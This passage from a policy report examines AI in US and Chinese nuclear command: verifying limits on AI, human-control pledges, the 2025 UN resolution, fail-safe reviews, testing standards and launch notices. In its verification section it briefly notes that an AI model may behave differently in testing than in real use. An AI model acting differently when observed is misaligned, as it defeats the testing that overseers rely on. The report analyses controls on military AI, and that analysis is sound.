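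The ABM Treaty did not prevent this either. Many supporters had expected the offensive race to slow once neither side had to overcome a large missile defence. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), MIRVs gave the race enough momentum to continue anyway.

### Whether a hardware limit would move the race into software

A limit on AI-related hardware could fail in much the same way. Suppose a treaty limits a country's radar satellites so that they pass over any given missile launcher only twice during a search. If software recognises the launcher on 30 per cent of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of finding it at least once is 51 per cent. Software that recognises it on 70 per cent of passes raises the chance to 91 per cent without adding satellites. Matching that with the old software would take about seven passes, and so three and a half times as many satellites. Such an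 improvement would be harder to observe than MIRVs, which had to be flight-tested where the other side could watch, because engineers can test recognition software indoors on stored images.

Limits on computer chips have the same weakness. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a fixed number of chips would do the work of four times as many after two years.

Limiting sensors could still be worthwhile, because better software would help a country find launchers only in the images it had. Cold War negotiators learned to block substitutes for the weapons they limited. The ABM Treaty banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, as well as rapid reloading and the testing of other missiles against incoming warheads. START I capped the total weight that each side's missiles could carry at 3,600 tonnes, however that weight was divided into warheads.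 A comparable limit on satellites would cover how much ground they could image in a day as well as their number.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

If the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the software that selects nuclear targets, inspectors could examine the computers at a headquarters and find nothing wrong, but a technician could install the banned program an hour after they left. Loading extra warheads onto a missile is harder to hide because it takes a crane, a trained crew and several hours, and the inspectors might return and count them. Deleting a program is also harder to verify than destroying a missile. INF inspectors could watch a missile burn and know that it was gone, but a copy of a deleted program may remain on a drive in someone's desk.

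Inspectors could detect changes to an approved program with a hash, a short number computed from a file. They would record the program's hash and check it on the next visit, and a different hash would mean that someone had altered the file. A match would show that the approved file was still there, but not that commanders were using it. The inspectors would also have to trust the computer that calculated the hash, which would belong to the country they were inspecting.

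Inspectors could not establish what an AI system does by reading its code. Fujimoto and Benz point out that missile inspections relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could judge by the same standard. Both would interpret a neutron count the same way, for example, but no comparable measurement shows how an AI model will behave in a crisis. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet give answers that all experts would accept. A model may also behave differently in testing than in use. The same image software can find missile launchers, fuel lorries or flood damage, so compliance with a ban would often depend on how people use the software.

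Even an honest government would have reasons to refuse to let the other side examine its software. If China obtained a copy of the American software that recognises its launchers, its engineers could test netting and paint until the software no longer recognised them. The same conflict between openness and security discourages inspections of mobile missiles, but a single copy of the software could reveal a weakness in every sensor that uses it.

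### What inspectors could check instead

Inspectors could examine the equipment and people around the software. Launch controls are the most promising place to start. At a missile base chosen at random, inspectors could trace the wiring and confirm that the launch circuit stays inactive until two officers turn separate keys. The host country could cover everything else, as the United States and Russia covered warheads during New START inspections. This would be good evidence that a program could not launch those missiles through that circuit. It would not rule out a hidden second circuit or another route, such as the US aircraft whose crews can launch silo missiles by radio if the underground crews are dead. It also would not show whether the order the officers received began with a machine's recommendation.

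Separating networks would keep AI software off the computers that carry nuclear orders. Inspectors could look for cables between the two and for devices that let data flow in only one direction, but they would prove only that no connection existed at that place on that day. A technician could add one later or carry a program across on a portable drive, which is probably how the Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. An officer could also read an AI system's advice on one screen and type it into another. Giving inspectors a map of the network would carry its own risk, because an attacker could use it. American policy is also moving away from separation. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, includes nuclear command among the systems to connect.

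Duty rosters and written procedures can reveal that human control is missing more easily than they can prove it exists. If two officers have to review 1,000 alerts in a shift, inspectors could reasonably doubt that they are checking much. But a roster of 40 names does not prove that those people have any real say. A government could bring in extra staff for an inspection or suspend the procedures in a crisis.

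Test records could serve some of the purpose for AI that telemetry served for missiles, by showing that engineers had tested a warning program with false alarms, damaged sensors and deliberate deception, and how often it failed. But a missile broadcasts its telemetry, so the other side can record it and compare it with the tester's data. A country testing an AI program would produce the only record, and it could run 20 tests and hand over only the three best results. Inspectors would learn more by bringing their own sealed test cases, though the results would apply only to the version they tested. Companies have already published some of their testing standards, and Perry World House sees this as an advantage because an agreement could refer to those standards without exposing a classified programme.

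Foreign officers could also watch exercises that test how staff handle attack warnings from AI. There is a precedent in the 1986 Stockholm agreement, under which countries in Europe began inviting observers from the other alliance to large military manoeuvres. Observers at an AI exercise might see a simulated warning, with a planted error, move from the sensors to the people who brief the leader. If the staff caught the error and overruled the software, that would show they can. However, the hosts could rehearse the exercise beforehand, and the observers might learn how many minutes the country needs to respond to a real attack.

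Using several of these checks together would make cheating harder. If each of the five had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret automatic launch system, and they failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 83 per cent. But a government could hide the system in an undeclared bunker, where all five would miss it. START I allowed inspections of some suspect sites, but inspectors needed a reason to suspect one, and a room full of servers would be hard to detect by satellite.

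A small violation could also matter much more than it did under New START, where a few extra warheads hardly changed the balance between forces of 1,550. A single hidden connection that let software launch missiles would defeat the purpose of a ban on such launches. But governments have much less reason to cheat on that ban than on a limit on software that finds launchers, because few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them.

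### Restraint without verification

The largest example of nuclear restraint without inspections came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

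Bush acted mainly because the Soviet Union was falling apart. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon become independent. Bush wanted to give Moscow a reason to bring them home, and a treaty would have taken too long. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose. Many could reach only Germany, which had just reunified, or Eastern Europe, where the Soviet alliance had dissolved. Gorbachev wanted to gather the Soviet weapons before he lost control of them, and Bush's announcement let him present this as a matching concession. He also needed to save money and keep Western support.

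Each government therefore gained from its own cuts even if the other cheated. Washington has since accused Russia of failing to complete its pledges and estimates that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, but neither side ever gave the other the right to count its warheads. The cuts are also easy to reverse, and the United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines.

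The 2002 Moscow Treaty was legally binding but had no verification provisions either. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, let each side decide which warheads counted, and applied the limit on only one day, 31 December 2012. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that detailed checks were unnecessary because both countries already planned to make the cuts.

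The 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons fits this pattern, since neither Washington nor Beijing appears to want a machine with the power to launch them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each government might even insist that its rival keep people in charge. By contrast, a country that gave up software for finding missile launchers would lose something it wants and could not know whether its rival had done the same.

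### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Scholars disagree about how far nuclear treaties can guide AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general technology used throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too fast for negotiations to keep up. They also point out that governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

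Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence and stability, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. One cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

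The works that Hatz reviewed differ most on verification. Several express doubt that inspectors could check software as closely as missiles. Baker argues that verification might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips, and Hickey draws on the INF Treaty to argue for making military and civilian AI systems easier to tell apart. But chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controls on chips cannot undo the release of a trained model.

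Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide and want AI researchers to help lead verification work, since diplomats cannot do it without them. They acknowledge that biological weapons may be a closer match to AI. The 1972 treaty that bans these weapons has never had a formal inspection system, partly because companies and universities use the same equipment for peaceful research.

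One of their proposals is to monitor the computing power that goes into military AI. They hypothesize that computing power indicates danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. The hypothesis seems most plausible for large models that plan operations or advise commanders. It is less convincing for software that spots missile launchers in satellite images, which may need far less computing power and is among the uses China has most reason to fear.

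## Measures proposed for AI in nuclear forces

Several proposals for AI in nuclear forces would need less inspection than a treaty limit. Most build on the human-control pledge that Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could do all of the following without breaking it:

- classify a flash in a satellite image as a missile launch
- estimate how likely the launch is to be an attack
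- match the surviving warheads to targets
- draft and rank the options that a leader sees
- choose an enemy missile brigade or warning radar as a target for conventional weapons

The last item nearly mattered in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues write that these missiles use AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. As far as anyone knows, people ordered the attack, so it would have complied with a human-control pledge.

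The first four items are hard to list in full because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other sensors and networks feed information into them. Shanahan therefore wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, even if the software runs outside those systems.

### What each country means by human control

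The United States uses different standards for nuclear and conventional weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, meaning that a person must act before the process can continue. For other weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues explain that American officials prefer "judgment" for conventional weapons because nobody can steer a missile continuously from launch to impact. An officer might exercise that judgment hours earlier, by setting where a weapon may attack and which types of target it may hit.

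China usually uses the term "human control" but rarely names the weapons it means. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, it said that people must control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time. The 2024 pledge named nuclear weapons. A year later, China's arms control white paper went back to "relevant weapons systems" and introduced the phrase "human primacy" in its English version, as Saalman points out. China has not explained which systems are relevant or what control involves, though the white paper does not withdraw the pledge.

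Russia objects to outsiders setting any standard. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has said that discussing "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement is inappropriate. The commander of its nuclear missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That is reassuring for now, but "currently" implies that this view could change.

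Many campaigners and smaller states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control," which the United States avoids. It generally means that a person understands the weapon and the situation, can limit the weapon's targets and the area and time in which it operates, and can stop it. Talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 produced a weaker text after opposition from the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

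The differences matter when an officer has little time. Ford cites a report that an American officer using the Maven targeting system could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. If one of the targets is a DF-26 launcher, the officer's approval could satisfy the American standard and perhaps the Chinese one, provided someone can still call off the strike. It would probably not be meaningful control if the officer did not know that the launcher might be carrying a nuclear missile.

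### A more exact pledge

A clearer version would describe what people have to do:

Under the proposed measures, only a person could order the use of nuclear weapons. That person would have to decide after learning of the events that prompt the order, and could not arrange in advance for a machine to give it. At least two people would have to take separate physical actions to launch a nuclear weapon. Officers who brief the decision-maker would have to say which warnings, assessments and options came from AI, and provide the original sensor readings on request. Software could propose nuclear targets, but a named officer would have to approve every new or changed target. Before any attack, including a conventional one, on the other country's nuclear weapons, missile-warning sensors or nuclear command posts, a senior commander would have to know the target's nuclear role and approve the attack.

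The first article would ban a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system but not the version Moscow built, in which officers in a bunker made the final decision. China might still dislike it, because it would raise questions about who could order a launch if an attack killed the leadership in Beijing. The second would be easy for the United States, whose missile crews already work this way, but China would have to reveal something about its secret launch procedures.

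Both militaries could object that the third article would take time during an attack and create a record worth stealing. The United States might refuse the fourth because it would slow a nuclear war plan. Ford, who generally expects leaders to keep launch authority, sees some logic in letting AI allocate weapons once all-out nuclear war has begun, even though this would be inconsistent with the 2024 pledge.

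The fifth article would do the most to prevent inadvertent escalation over Taiwan, but it is the least likely to survive negotiation. American commanders would worry that China could shield conventional missiles by putting nuclear equipment next to them. China would have to let the United States learn which launchers are nuclear, information it has good reason to hide. The two governments could more realistically agree on the first two articles and adopt the others as internal rules.

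### National policies and the UN vote

Existing American policy is broader than the pledge in one respect, because the 2022 review applies to all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. That year the United States, Britain and France used almost the same words in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. "Informing" a decision could include missile warning and advice. But the three countries did not define "critical", and Shanahan notes that their paper does not mention AI.

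Congress has been less specific. A 2023 bill to ban federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems did not become law. The defence act passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The provision includes no test for warning software and no penalty. The Trump administration has not published a replacement for the 2022 review, so it is unclear how much of that review still guides the Pentagon.

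In October 2025 Mexico introduced a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Its delegate said that failing to address the risks could lead to catastrophe, and stressed that the text created no new mechanism and would cost nothing (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), does not bind governments. It demands human "control and oversight" over the whole nuclear command system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice.

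The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-armed state voted no or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

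France and Britain voted against the nuclear resolution even though it cited their own policy approvingly. One possible reason is that the resolution covers the entire command system, while their policy covers only "critical" actions. The United States said it voted against a broader resolution on military AI because that resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that outlook. By abstaining, China avoided both opposing a principle it had accepted in 2024 and agreeing to publish anything about its command system.

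### The REAIM summits

A smaller group of governments has discussed the subject at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a *Blueprint for Action* that called for "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not China or India. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a new set of principles. They included Britain and France but not the United States or China.

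Some non-nuclear states dislike the human-control principle for a different reason. Their officials said in private, according to Su and colleagues, that it might make a nuclear attack seem legitimate as long as a person ordered it. A 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included the principle, but the United States dropped it while seeking support from other countries.

### Fail-safe reviews

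In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways that a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake, or without a valid order. Reviewers examine how the weapons, warning systems, communications and procedures could each fail, and recommend fixes. The review helps even if no other country conducts one, so the government can keep the findings secret.

There is some evidence that these reviews lead to changes. After an American review in the early 1990s, chaired by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, the Navy added a coded lock to the launch systems of its missile submarines. The United States conducted another review in 2022. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. A useful first step would be to list every AI program whose output could reach a nuclear commander, including those run by intelligence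 agencies. Reviewers could then feed each program false data and see how far the error spreads before anyone notices.

Chinese experts have at least discussed the idea. On 9 and 10 November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, took former senior American officials to Beijing to discuss such reviews with Chinese experts and former officials. NTI organised this third round of the dialogue with the Grandview Institution in Beijing and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Participants worked on principles for conducting reviews and compared views on the risks AI might add. They attended in a personal capacity, without committing either government, and NTI announced no agreed text. Former officials can explain the idea to people still in office, but China has not said that it will conduct a review.

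### A promise not to interfere with nuclear command

The United States and China could also promise not to hack, jam or bomb each other's nuclear command networks. AI could make such hacking easier. Ford adds that both countries would probably use AI to detect intrusions. A false alarm from that software could convince a government that its enemy was about to disable its nuclear forces.

American planners have taken this kind of attack seriously before. Ford describes a unit the Joint Chiefs of Staff created in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet networks and inserting false signals into them, as part of a strategy against Soviet missile submarines. One participant later recalled the view that "we cannot afford not to do this if war broke out one day". If both countries renounced such attacks, the United States would give up a possible way to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, and China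 would have to leave alone the satellites that warn Washington of nuclear missiles, even when they help defend Guam against conventional ones.

The two sides would also need to know which networks the promise covered. India and Pakistan offer a partial model. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they exchange lists of those facilities every January. But the agreement covers sites such as reactors and fuel plants, not military command posts, and a list of command posts would be far more useful to an attacker. The United States and China might therefore list only what the other can already see, such as large radars and warning satellites.

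Cyber espionage is harder to include. Su and colleagues cite talks in which American and Chinese experts warned that spying on nuclear networks could undermine stability, and that a third party might attack such a network to start a war. Neither government is likely to stop spying, but they could make a narrower promise to ban code that disables or alters a nuclear network and to require a person to approve any operation that might enter one. Even this promise would be difficult to verify, because the same hidden access can be used for spying or sabotage.

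*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might stop a targeting program from assigning a weapon to a listed radar until a senior commander had approved it. A country could install a firebreak without waiting for its rival, but the rival would have no way to know whether it was switched on.

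### Testing standards for decision support

Shared testing standards would let each country test its own software with some of the same methods. The two governments might agree to test any program that advises nuclear commanders in the kind of trial described earlier, and to reject it if officers using it catch fewer planted errors than officers without it. Each could publish its methods and keep the results secret.

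Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which places heavier duties on companies whose systems pose greater risks. Under this approach, a program that schedules truck repairs would face light testing, and one that assesses a missile attack would face the strictest. They also suggest a way to shut down a dangerous system. But switching off warning software during an attack could also be dangerous, so crews would have to practise working without it.

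Kimball goes further and proposes independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations. Audits would be more credible than a government's own assurance, but neither military is likely to let outsiders see where its warning system fails. A failed test would also show an enemy what to exploit.

### Wider notice of missile launches

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on launch notices. Such an agreement could cover long-range missiles and space rockets, and perhaps large exercises with regional missiles such as the DF-26. Warning centres could load the notices directly into their software, which would reduce the chance of one getting lost, as Norway's notice to Russia of a research rocket launch did in 1995. The software should still flag a launch that matches a notice, since an attacker could announce a strike as a test.

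A reliable notification system would also make a missing notice more alarming. Suppose that during a crisis Chinese officers see one missile rise from the Pacific and put the chance that it begins an attack at 5 per cent. They believe Washington announces 95 per cent of tests but would also send a false notice before 10 per cent of attacks. If the launch matches a notice, their estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent. If there is no notice, it rises to 49 per cent, so a clerk's failure to send one could turn a routine test into an emergency. Both sides would need a quick way to ask about an unannounced launch.

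### Objections to pledges and standards

A pledge may restrain only countries that already intend to keep it. This is a serious objection to a promise not to interfere with nuclear command, because a government preparing such an attack could sign and leave its malware in place. If the victim found the malware, it might be more alarmed than if there had been no promise. The objection is weaker for the ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, because a country would gain little by cheating, and a public commitment gives its officers and lawyers grounds to reject a contractor's proposal that breaks it. Fail-safe reviews avoid the problem because a country benefits from fixing its own weapons whatever its rival does.

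Ford calls the 2024 pledge "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are unlikely to hand over their most important power to a computer. That is probably true of American and Chinese leaders today. But North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although it is unclear whether a machine would carry it out. The Soviet Union also considered a fully automatic system. Such a system is easier to rule out before a country has built it or come to rely on it. Ford also argues that AI in conventional war, which the pledge does not cover, is the greater danger, and that point is harder to answer.

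Some rules could also discourage software that makes nuclear war less likely. A president who wanted to spare certain targets might have only a few prepared options and a few minutes to choose. Ford thinks AI could help design an alternative and estimate how many civilians it would kill. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would block this use, along with programs that detect false alarms. The draft pledge above permits both if officers disclose the software's role. But cautious officials might delay a useful program to avoid the paperwork, so testing standards should compare new software with the people and equipment it would replace instead of requiring it to be perfect.

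### The measures compared

The table also includes the AI incident channel and the limits on launcher-finding software discussed earlier.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Can the other side see compliance? | What each side gives up | Government support by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | A machine orders a nuclear launch | No | Both: an option neither seems to want | Both |
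| More exact pledge | Leaders rely on AI without knowing it, or commanders hit nuclear forces unawares | Only some launch controls | US: speed in targeting. China: secrecy about launch authority and launchers | Neither, though 2022 US policy covers part of it |
| UN resolution | AI weakens human control anywhere in nuclear command | Only whether a country publishes a policy | Both: some secrecy | US voted no; China abstained |
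| REAIM texts | Careless use of military AI | Hardly | Both: little | US endorsed the 2024 text but not the 2026 one; China endorsed neither |
| Fail-safe reviews | Accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch | Whether a review took place, but not its quality | Both: money and staff time | US has conducted reviews; China has announced none |
| Non-interference with nuclear command | A country fears losing control of its weapons | Only if the victim detects an attack | US: a way to limit damage in a nuclear war. China: attacks on US warning satellites | Neither |
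| Shared testing standards | False warnings and bad advice | Methods, but not results | Both: faster deployment and some secrecy | Neither, for nuclear systems |
| Wider launch notice | A test looks like an attack | Yes, because sensors detect launches | US: little. China: some secrecy about tests | US welcomed China's notice in 2024; China has a formal agreement only with Russia |
| AI incident channel | An accident looks like an attack | Only if an incident comes to light | Both: embarrassing details | Both, but key terms are missing |
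| Limits on software that finds launchers | A first strike looks possible | Hardly | US: a likely lead. China: a chance to catch up | Neither |
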